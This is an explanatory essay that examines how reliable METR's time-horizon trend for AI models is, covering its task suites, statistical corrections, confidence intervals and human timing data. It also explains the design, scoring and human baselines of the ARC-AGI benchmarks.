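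The trend since 2024 is faster on TH1.1 than on TH1.0, more because older models scored lower than because the newest ones scored higher. The horizon of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, fell from 9.2 minutes on TH1.0 to about 5 minutes on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 560 days after GPT-4o. The TH1.0 values give five doublings in that time, one every 113 days, and the TH1.1 values give six, one every 93 days. METR got similar figures, 109 and 89 days, by fitting all the record-setting models since 2024. About 85% of the additional doubling comes from GPT-4o's lower value and about 15% from Opus 4.5's higher one.

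GPT-4o's estimated time horizon fell because METR changed both its testing software and its tasks. Either change alone lowered the estimate to about 6 minutes. METR says the new software explains only a small share of the changes across all models, which is probably true, but GPT-4o is near the start of the most-quoted stretch of the trend.

The 89-day figure may still be right. METR removed or repaired faulty tasks for TH1.1, so the lower values for old models may well be more accurate. But METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. It thinks they therefore reflect a slightly different trend from the old tasks.

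TH1.1 gives a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. This is barely compatible with the old suite's estimate, whose confidence interval starts at 129 days. But METR points out that this interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. The gap between their estimates is therefore more surprising than the interval suggests.

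### A correction in March and a ceiling in May

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake concerned regularization, a penalty that keeps a fit's coefficients from becoming extreme. The penalty affects the fit most when there is little data to counteract it, as with a model that fails very few tasks. If it makes the slope too shallow, the curve falls to 50% at too long a task length. For example, if a model's 80% horizon is three hours, its 50% horizon is about 15 hours with a slope of 0.6, but about 12 hours, or 20% less, with a slope of 0.7.

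METR published its January table before this correction, so the table's values for recent models are somewhat too high. That may be why Lee, writing in April, gave GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours instead of 3 hours and 34 minutes. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was also probably larger than it looks in the first table above, which uses the uncorrected value for Opus 4.5.

A 20% cut to a model's time horizon is about a third of a doubling. If horizons double every four months, the cut moves the model back along the trend by five or six weeks. That hardly changes a trend that covers several years, but it could noticeably change one that starts in 2025.

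The shortage of hard tasks was a bigger problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, which carries a warning about values above 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the commotion that followed on X, where one enthusiast declared that AI was taking off.

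The figure could not support that conclusion or the opposite one, because "at least 16 hours" is a lower limit. The true value could have been 16 hours, 32 hours or more. METR had added Opus 4.6, with its horizon of about 12 hours, 77 days earlier. If Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours, horizons were doubling about every six months during that time, which would be a return to the old pace. If it was 32 hours, they were doubling in less than two months, which would be faster than any doubling time METR had published.

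For some months, people who wanted a number for newer models had to infer one from other measures. Naam reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such an estimate can't replace a measurement, because it relies on the index and the time horizon keeping the same relationship beyond the range in which METR has measured both. Todd's estimate turned out close to what METR later reported.

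### The update of November 2026

METR released its own new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues tested publicly available models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, so the results don't cover models that companies use only internally. The new suite, TH2, has longer and more open-ended tasks. METR tested both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the models did much worse on work that needs judgment.

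*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is tenfold growth in a year.

Whether this is faster or slower than before depends on which earlier figure it is compared with. The original plot showed a doubling every seven months. Newsroom America says it showed one every four months, which would make 3.6 months a slight acceleration, but "four months" better describes the TH1.1 trend since 2023, at 131 days. The new figure would be a slowdown from the 89 days that TH1.1 gave for the period since 2024, but it is almost identical to the 109 days that TH1.0 gave for the same period. Neither Faisal nor Newsroom America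 says which year the new fit starts from, so nobody can tell which comparison is right.

Comparing individual models' horizons gives a rough check. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, horizons doubled every 112 days from GPT-5 to Astra, every 97 days from Claude Opus 4.5 to Astra, and every 121 days from Claude Opus 4.6 to Astra. These figures are imprecise because they mix two task suites and treat "about a working week" as exactly 40 hours, but all three are close to 3.6 months. The faster pace that began around 2024 seems to have lasted through most of 2026, and there is no good evidence yet that it has sped up further.

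The human times are probably the weakest part of the new trend. According to Faisal, most of those in the new suite are estimates. METR had already been relying more on estimates for long tasks. It had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks that take eight hours or more in TH1.0, and on 5 of 31 in TH1.1. Cost must be a large part of the reason, since having three people attempt each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours, more than all the human testing in the original study. If people failed as often as they did in that study, about half of those hours would produce no usable measurement.

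Errors in estimated task times can distort the growth rate as well as individual horizons. The growth rate would stay the same if every estimate were off by the same proportion, but it would change if only the longest tasks were off, because those tasks largely determine the newest models' horizons. At 3.6 months per doubling, a year contains 3.3 doublings. Suppose week-long tasks really take people half as long as METR estimates, while the times for the shorter tasks that determined the previous year's horizons are correct. Then the year contained only 2.3 doublings, and the true doubling time was 5.1 months. If the week-long tasks really take twice as long as METR estimates, the true doubling time was 2.8 months.

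Errors in the human times may be less harmful than that. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in November 2026, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. By comparison, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens it by 55% on TH1.1. But the reanalysis could not test one kind of error that grows with task difficulty. If METR gave its harder tasks to its more capable testers, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and horizons have grown faster than METR's trend indicates. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

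## How certain are the time-horizon figures?

The time horizons of the newest models rest on very few tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relies on The Decoder's reporting. METR has also had to estimate how long people take on most of the tasks of eight hours or more. The sample was also small in 2025, when the best models had horizons of between one and four hours and METR had just 14 tasks of that length, according to *How to game the METR plot* by the forum user shash42.

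With so few tasks, a single one can change the estimate a lot. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one could change Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. He was presumably using the figure from before METR's March correction, which lowered it to about 12 hours. METR's confidence interval for this model is 5 to 66 hours, which spans more than a year of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

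### Why the upper end is open

METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws at random from the existing task families, then from the tasks within them, then from the individual runs, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the horizon and repeats the whole procedure many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the results. It shows how much a model's horizon would vary if METR picked other tasks of the same kind.

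The interval for Opus 4.6 stretches much further up than down. To see why, take an invented model that solves 90% of one-hour tasks and faces five tasks that take 16 hours. If METR's curve had to pass through just these two success rates, it would give the following horizons:

| 16-hour tasks solved | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 30 hours |
| 4 of 5 | about 1,800 hours |
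| 5 of 5 | none, because the curve never comes down to 50% |

A real fit uses all 228 tasks and varies less than this, but it has the same asymmetry. When a model fails most of the 16-hour tasks, its horizon must be shorter than 16 hours, and its results on the many shorter tasks show how much shorter. When it solves most of them, its horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but only the slope of a nearly flat curve indicates how much longer. Some of METR's random draws contain few of the tasks that Opus 4.6 fails, and those draws produce the very long horizons at the top of the interval.

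Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty, but only temporarily. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1.0 and 2.3 times on METR's enlarged suite. For Opus 4.6, released about three months after Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote in METR's note on limitations that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain because all the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons together. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert gives as 8.5 to 55 hours, lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6.

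### What the choice of curve contributes

The intervals account for the choice of tasks but not the choice of statistical method. Alexander Barry examined the method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note METR published in March 2026.

METR's curve predicts that a capable model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. If a model passes 90% of the tasks on which the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make those failures more likely. This makes the 50% horizon too long, as the March mistake did. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The same flattening may partly explain why Opus 4.5's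 80% horizon barely exceeded GPT-5's.

Barry then tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve. They included a ceiling of 99.5% on reliability, one slope shared by all models, and several flexible curves that follow the data without a fixed formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To find out which curves predict best, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. The shared slope did best, apparently because METR's data are too noisy to make a separate slope for each model worth estimating.

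Most of these variations stay within METR's confidence intervals, and Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from the machine learning problems in RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half.

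Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at optimization problems, which make up most of RE-Bench. If so, 7 hours and 12 hours are both defensible horizons for the same model, and 34 tasks account for the difference.

Barry was least sure about errors in the human times. Judging by tasks that several people completed, 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For METR's estimates, the factor is four. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor complains that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of their task and 10 for the hard version.

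Errors like these probably make the longest tasks seem longer than they are, because a task is more likely to end up among the longest if its recorded time is too high than too low. A model that solves those tasks would then get too long a horizon. When Barry capped every task at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10% to 15%. Barry also added artificial noise to the human times, measured how much it changed the horizons, and extrapolated backwards to noise-free times. By this method, Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, or 36% shorter, though Barry couldn't rule out anything between no reduction and 60%.

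The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If the correction is right, the noise has inflated the newest models' horizon estimates, which makes recent growth look faster than it was. A 36% reduction is about two thirds of a doubling, or twice the largest effect of METR's March correction.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI depends on human time. They compared four statistical models using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

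Their baseline is METR's equation with the shared slope from Barry's note, so AI models differ only in *a*, the height of the curve. A better AI model then has a higher chance of success at every task length, which isn't guaranteed when slopes differ. The baseline predicted unseen results better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures.

Their first new model replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

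log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · f(log₂(t))

The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it never falls, because Nguyen and Fithian assume that longer tasks don't get easier. All 26 AI models share the same f. Barry had tried splines without much success, probably because each AI model had its own spline, and a single model's data isn't enough to determine so many bends.

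The other new model uses item response theory and gives each task its own difficulty, θ:

θ = f(log₂(t)) + family effect + task effect

The log-odds of success are then a − b · θ. The family effect accounts for a whole family of tasks, such as crosswords, being harder for AI than their length suggests, and the task effect does the same for a single task. These effects replace METR's practice of giving large families less weight. The statistical model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. All runs had the same outcome for 83% of the pairs of task and AI model, whereas the baseline, which treats runs as independent, predicts about 60%. Eight passes on one task are therefore much weaker evidence of ability than one pass on each of eight tasks.

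A more flexible model usually fits its training data better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on tasks they had held back. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using models fitted to the other four. They scored the predicted probabilities with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the Brier score, which is the average squared error. They also scored the 50% and 80% horizons directly, adding a penalty each time an AI model failed a task shorter than its horizon or passed a longer one. They calculated each of these four scores with three different weightings of tasks and families.

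Both new models beat the baseline on all 12 measures, but only by a small margin. For most individual AI models, the advantage could be due to chance, so the evidence for the new models comes from pooling the results for all 26 AI models.

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain. The finding matters most for six GPT-4-era AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their re-estimated horizons fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new methods nearly agree.

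Steady progress can look like an acceleration followed by a slowdown if task difficulty rises slowly over some range of task lengths. Suppose AI models improve at a constant rate that normally doubles their time horizon every four months, but between 3 and 30 minutes, each doubling of the time humans need adds only a fifth of the usual difficulty. The horizon would go from 3 to 30 minutes in under three months, then take 13 months to reach 5 hours.

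METR's chart largely avoids this problem, somewhat by accident. METR fits a straight line where the true relationship bends, so a model's horizon depends on its results at all task lengths. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates, the *a* values, to METR's axis, they were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). The horizons from the item-response model were visibly further from METR's. So the faster growth since 2024 is probably not an artifact of the flat stretch, even though GPT-4o, near the start of that trend, had a horizon of about five minutes. The minutes on METR's axis are less trustworthy. Nguyen and Fithian think that if difficulty really is flat across that stretch, METR's measure is a good measure of ability but shouldn't be called a time horizon.

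They don't challenge the exponential growth, and their models don't use release dates. They also assume that METR's tasks represent real work and that the human times are meaningful and accurate. They warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours, and that a method that assumes a straight line would not reveal another flat or steep stretch. This warning applies to TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues published the following month.

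### The people METR timed

Witkin argues that the data on human completion times are too poor to support any of these calculations. METR recruited the HCAST testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. About 140 engineers made 563 attempts, which gave the original study about three successful times per task, often from the same people. Witkin considers it unscientific to infer from three acquaintances how long software engineers in general would need.

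Witkin objects that METR paid its testers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly, but METR also paid bonuses that rewarded speed. By Witkin's account, someone who completed a task received half the hourly rate multiplied by the testers' average time, and the fastest tester received the full rate multiplied by that average. At $80 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, the bonus for being fastest is $320, as much as the pay for four more hours. A tester with a good chance of winning that bonus has reason to hurry, while one who has fallen behind does not and earns $80 for each extra hour. The scheme may well have made some of the times too long, though much less than hourly pay alone would have.

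The testers also lacked the context that people have in their own jobs. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* points to an experiment in the original paper, in which outside testers worked on real problems from one of METR's code repositories. They took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers. The AI models' success rates fitted METR's other results only when task length was measured by the outsiders' times. Measured by the maintainers' times, a two-hour horizon would be between 7 and 24 minutes. METR accepts this limitation, which considerably changes what the chart implies for a company that wants to know whether AI can replace its experienced staff.

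Discarding the testers' failed attempts has the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account lengthens the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with the testers' success rates. METR requires 50% success at every task length, but people also fail more often as tasks get longer. A model that solves 40% of very long tasks may already do better than the testers, even though those tasks are beyond its METR horizon. However, the pay scheme probably lowered the testers' success rates, as it did their own time horizon.

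Kwa replies to several of these points in METR's note. He agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's testers. He stands by leaving out the failures but concedes that counting them would raise the task times. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also raise them, by about 25%. He thinks METR's choices were reasonable and that consistency matters more than any one choice, because the aim was to estimate how fast horizons grow.

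### Errors of level and errors of slope

That defence works for errors that are the same at every task length. Such errors make all the time horizons too long or too short, but they don't change the slope of the trend line, so the doubling time is still right.

An error that grows with task length changes both. Let T be a task's true length and R the length METR records, and suppose that

R = k · T^g

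When g is 1, every recorded task time is wrong by the same factor, k. When g is greater than 1, the overestimate grows with task length. Taking logarithms gives log₂(R) = log₂(k) + g · log₂(T), where R is the recorded time and T is the true time. Each time the recorded horizon doubles, the true horizon grows by only 1/g of a doubling, so the true doubling time is g times the measured one.

The flaws in the human times push in different directions:

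| Flaw | Effect on horizons | Effect on measured growth if the flaw is worse for long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Testers are more skilled than ordinary professionals | too short | too slow |
| Hourly pay rewards slow work | too long | too fast |
| METR discards failed attempts | too short | too slow |
| Testers lack the context that regular staff have | too long, compared with regular staff | too fast |
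| Random errors put some tasks wrongly among the longest | too long for the newest models | too fast |

Nobody knows how these errors add up. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. So Witkin is right that the chart is a poor guide to how long a task a given model can handle. But the flaws he describes don't justify his claim that it conveys almost nothing of substance. To hide the growth in horizons since 2019, an error would have to be thousands of times worse for the longest tasks than for the shortest.

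Even a large error in the human task times would change the long-run doubling time only slightly because, as Kwa points out, METR's task lengths differ by a factor of roughly 10,000. If the times were correct for one-minute tasks but four times too long for tasks that really take 10,000 minutes, the true doubling time would be about 15% longer than measured, or about eight months instead of seven. Kwa adds that random errors in the human times made little difference when METR tested for them.

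Estimates of recent growth are far less certain because they depend on a much narrower range of tasks. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in the estimated times for long tasks could have led METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. By METR's estimates, horizons doubled about twice in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. If the long tasks take half as long as METR thinks, horizons doubled only once, which is the old pace. Barry wrote in a forum comment that he was surprised critics had paid so little attention to the estimated times, since the problem will grow as tasks get longer.

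Similar growth in other fields would make the time-horizon figures more credible, and METR has published trends for several. But Witkin, replying to readers of his Transformer essay, objected that many of the human times behind those trends were also annotators' guesses. Timing more people on the tasks would help most, but it is expensive and hard to arrange. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers to do it, because many would have to quit their jobs.

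## What does ARC-AGI test?

METR chooses tasks that resemble a programmer's work, whereas ARC-AGI uses puzzles unlike any job because of the theory of intelligence behind them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For example, it is reasonable to think that people who play chess well are intelligent, because learning to do so takes general ability, but a chess program can beat all of them and be unable to do anything else.

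### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the practice it gets) and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet also states this as a formula, but researchers could at best approximate it. ARC-AGI tries to hold knowledge and practice constant instead of using the formula to calculate scores.

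A fair comparison between people and machines needs tasks on which neither has a head start in knowledge. Language models have read far more than any person, while people have spent years learning what arrows and road signs mean. Chollet therefore based the ARC-AGI puzzles only on notions that people seem to be born with, which he took from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. These include objects that hold together and affect each other by contact, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles involve counting to about ten, but no words, arrows or pictures of things such as cats. Chollet concedes that psychologists haven't settled which notions are innate.

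To limit how much practice helps, Chollet gave each puzzle its own rule and showed test-takers only about three examples of it. Most of the puzzles are handmade because developers could reverse-engineer a program that generated them.

### One puzzle, from examples to score

In an invented puzzle adapted from one in Chollet's paper, the test-taker sees three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. In the first input, a red square is at the left edge and a blue bar runs down the right edge. In the output, the square is right next to the bar. In the second pair, a red line starts at the top and ends up resting on a blue bar at the bottom. In the third, a red square on the right ends up against a bar on the left. Nobody states the rule, but most people would soon see that the red object moves straight towards the blue bar until it touches it.

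The test grid is 10 by 10 cells, with a blue bar along the top and three red cells in an L-shape near the bottom. The test-taker has to construct the whole output, including its height and width. In the correct answer, the L has moved up and touches the bar. This requires treating the three red cells as one object, keeping its shape, and working out that the direction of movement depends on the bar, since nothing moved upwards in the examples.

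An answer counts only if all 100 cells are correct. Partial credit would reward answers that show no understanding. Moving three cells changes at most six cells of the grid, so someone who handed back the test input unchanged would get at least 94 right. ARC Prize now allows two attempts per test grid because some puzzles are ambiguous. Chollet originally allowed three. A system's score is the percentage of puzzles it solves.

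### Longer and more tangled rules

Chollet suggested that a successful system might write a small program for each puzzle, using a library of basic operations such as rotating or recolouring a shape. In the first public competition, in 2020, a crude version of this worked on many puzzles. Contestants' software tried combinations of operations until one turned every example input into its output. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry solved only 20% of the private puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%.

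Such a brute-force search works as long as the rules are short. With a library of 100 operations, there are a million possible sequences of three, which a computer can check quickly, but 10 billion sequences of five.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the coloured grids but has longer and more complex rules. ARC Prize removed from its test sets the tasks that the 2020 entries had solved, and added new ones with larger grids and more objects. In one task, the test-taker has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the matching hole. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one was placed, so the test-taker has to place them in order. Sometimes the context changes the rule, as when shapes stack up on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline. Other tasks define their own symbols. For example, a coloured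 rectangle with two holes might mean that every shape with two holes should take its colour. People needed 2.7 minutes per task on average, whereas they solved many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly.

The new version also fixed a leak of information about the private tasks. Organizers had used the same 100 tasks in four competitions and given contestants about 10,000 scores on them. Each score revealed a little about the tasks, so contestants could gradually tune their software to them without seeing them.

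ARC Prize (2025) created some of the new tasks by studying what AI reasoning systems got wrong, so the low scores at launch were partly by design. At its medium setting, OpenAI's o3 solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1 and 3% of ARC-AGI-2. The gap reflects how much harder the new puzzles were for the AI models of the time, not a setback for AI. Since o3 could already solve about half of the older puzzles, the later climb from 3% did not start from nothing.

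### A game without instructions

Even in 2019, Chollet thought the puzzle format was too limited, because people often solve real problems by making a guess, testing it and correcting it. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests this directly. ARC Prize also created it because it believed frontier models had trained on so many similar puzzles that they no longer had to work out much during the test (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

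Each environment is a small turn-based game on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the environment. Nobody tells it what the keys do, which object it controls or what counts as winning. It has to experiment to learn how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

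Each environment has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. To rule out success by luck, ARC Prize set a limit for random play of one win per 10,000 tries at a level. Tutorials can be easier to win by chance, and random play wins the first level of one public environment once in 355 tries. The designers also checked that environments differed, and considered two too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

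### How ARC Prize counts actions

On the first two versions, a system gets the same credit whether it solves a puzzle at once or after an enormous search, although Chollet's definition is about efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. In ARC-AGI-3, efficiency is part of the score. For each level that the agent completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

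S = min(1.15, h / a)²

The baseline comes from people who were playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize ranks the players who completed the level by how many actions they took and uses the median player, or the one with more actions of the middle two if the number of players is even. An agent that needs twice as many actions as this player gets a quarter of the credit.

The score for an environment with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, is

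E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

The second term is a weighted average of the level scores, in which later levels count for more and unfinished levels count as zero. The first term is a ceiling that prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The total score is the average over all environments.

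As printed, the level formula allows a score of 1.15², or about 1.32. The paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both set the maximum at 1.15, so the following example does too. It uses an invented environment with six levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (maximum) | 1.15 |
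| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 24 | 30 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.87 and the weights add up to 21, so the agent scores 32.7%. The ceiling for completing five of the six levels is 15/21, or 71%, so it doesn't affect this score.

This agent completed five of six levels and scored about a third. An agent that completed all six with twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. One that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 29%. A middling score on ARC-AGI-3 can therefore come from an agent that finishes every level inefficiently or from an efficient one that gets stuck, and it doesn't mean the same as a similar percentage on ARC-AGI-1 or -2.

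ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, mainly to save money. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason at length between moves without losing points, while the human testers had about 20 minutes for the whole game. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how much a system has to try out before it understands the game, and a system that needs very few moves may still need a lot of computing.

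### Who gets to see the tasks

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training and 120 evaluation tasks | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 environments | 55 | 55 |

Anyone can download the public tasks, train on them and inspect the answers. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks, which are unpublished, for its official leaderboard. Commercial models run on their owners' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the tasks there to test them, and a company could in principle keep a copy. ARC Prize reserves the private set for its competition, in which contestants hand over their software and it runs without an internet connection. Frontier models that are available only through a company's servers can't enter the competition, so their official scores always carry some risk that the tasks have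 leaked.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize matched the three test sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. So a system that does much better on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones has probably adapted to the public ones. This comparison doesn't work for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden environments harder and gave them different mechanics. ARC Prize keeps public scores off the official leaderboard and released software that scores 100% on the public environments by replaying human moves.

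### What "humans solve 100%" means

Evidence of how well people perform on ARC-AGI-1 was limited. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks, but ARC Prize had no results from a larger group tested under consistent conditions.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 people, mostly in San Diego. They came from many professions and earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. About nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A task qualified for the benchmark only if at least two people had each solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts.

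The claim that people solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that every task had at least two solvers. ARC Prize ensured this by dropping the tasks that didn't. The average tester solved 60%, according to the launch announcement that gives the 100% figure. Both figures can be true because different people can solve different tasks. If ten people each solve six out of ten tasks, the average is 60%, and every task can still have six solvers.

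Requiring only two solvers is also a low bar. If only one person in ten can solve a task, a group of ten will include at least two solvers about a quarter of the time, so some of the tasks may be too hard for most people. A system that scores 60% has matched the average tester, and one that scores 85% is well ahead, even though ARC Prize's table shows a human panel at 100%.

Chollet and colleagues also report averages higher than 60%. People succeeded in 62% of all attempts, including attempts at tasks that ARC Prize later rejected. For the selected tasks, the figure is 66% over all attempts and 75% when averaged task by task. These averages are probably higher because they include the easier training tasks, while the 60% appears to be for the semi-private set. All the averages may understate what people can do, because every task paid $5 regardless of difficulty, which gave testers who were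 short of time a reason to skip the hard ones.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate environments, 135 of which ended up in the benchmark. At least ten people tried each environment once, and to qualify, an environment needed at least two people to complete every level. "Humans solve 100%" therefore again describes the group, not a typical member. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ARC Prize's results for the 25 public environments. All ten people who tried one of them completed it, but only two of 14 completed another. Across all 25, people completed the whole environment in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The rate for the hidden environments is probably lower, since they are harder.

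Many of the people who failed came close. In the environment that two of 14 people completed, the ten best players all finished at least six of the nine levels.

The human baseline has the same weakness as METR's task times because both exclude people who failed. If only two players finish a late level, the slower one sets the baseline, and both are probably better than most people. ARC Prize used to take the second-best player on each level, but switched to the median because a lucky early choice could decide how many actions a level took. Even with the median, an agent that scores 100% has matched the people who succeeded, and the average tester would probably score far less.

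### General reasoning or a knack for grids?

Chollet hoped the puzzles would reveal something broader, partly because they resemble IQ tests, and people who do well on IQ tests tend to do well at many other kinds of mental work. But his own argument about chess counts against making the same inference for machines. A machine may have acquired a skill in a different way from a person, so it may lack the other abilities that usually accompany that skill in people. Chollet acknowledged that nobody had established the test's validity by showing that scores predict performance at other activities, and he called his claims "highly speculative".

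*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for only one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that intelligence is just efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it.

The best evidence that the puzzles measure something broader is historical. Between 2020 and early 2024, companies scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed around 34%. Scores then jumped with the first models that reason at length before answering, and *ARC-AGI-3* links that advance to the success of AI coding tools. This counts in the benchmark's favour, but it is a single event, and it doesn't show that ten more points on ARC-AGI correspond to any particular gain elsewhere.

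A correct answer doesn't prove that a system found the rule. In the red-and-blue puzzle, "move the red object to the opposite side of the grid" gives the right output for every grid shown, but it would fail if the red object were on the left and the bar at the bottom. *PotARCin* (2026) checks for this by testing whether AI models can reuse an ARC-AGI-1 task's rule in closely related applications.

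ARC-AGI scores may also depend on how well a model perceives the grid. People looking at the picture notice the red L immediately, but language models usually receive the grid as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. A cell and the one directly below it are ten numbers apart in the 10-by-10 puzzle, and 64 apart in a list of 4,096 in ARC-AGI-3. A model might fail because it misreads the grid, even if it could have worked out the rule, so rising scores might partly reflect better reading of grids. This difficulty doesn't prevent high scores, since models have come close to solving all of ARC-AGI-1, but it may have held back earlier models considerably.

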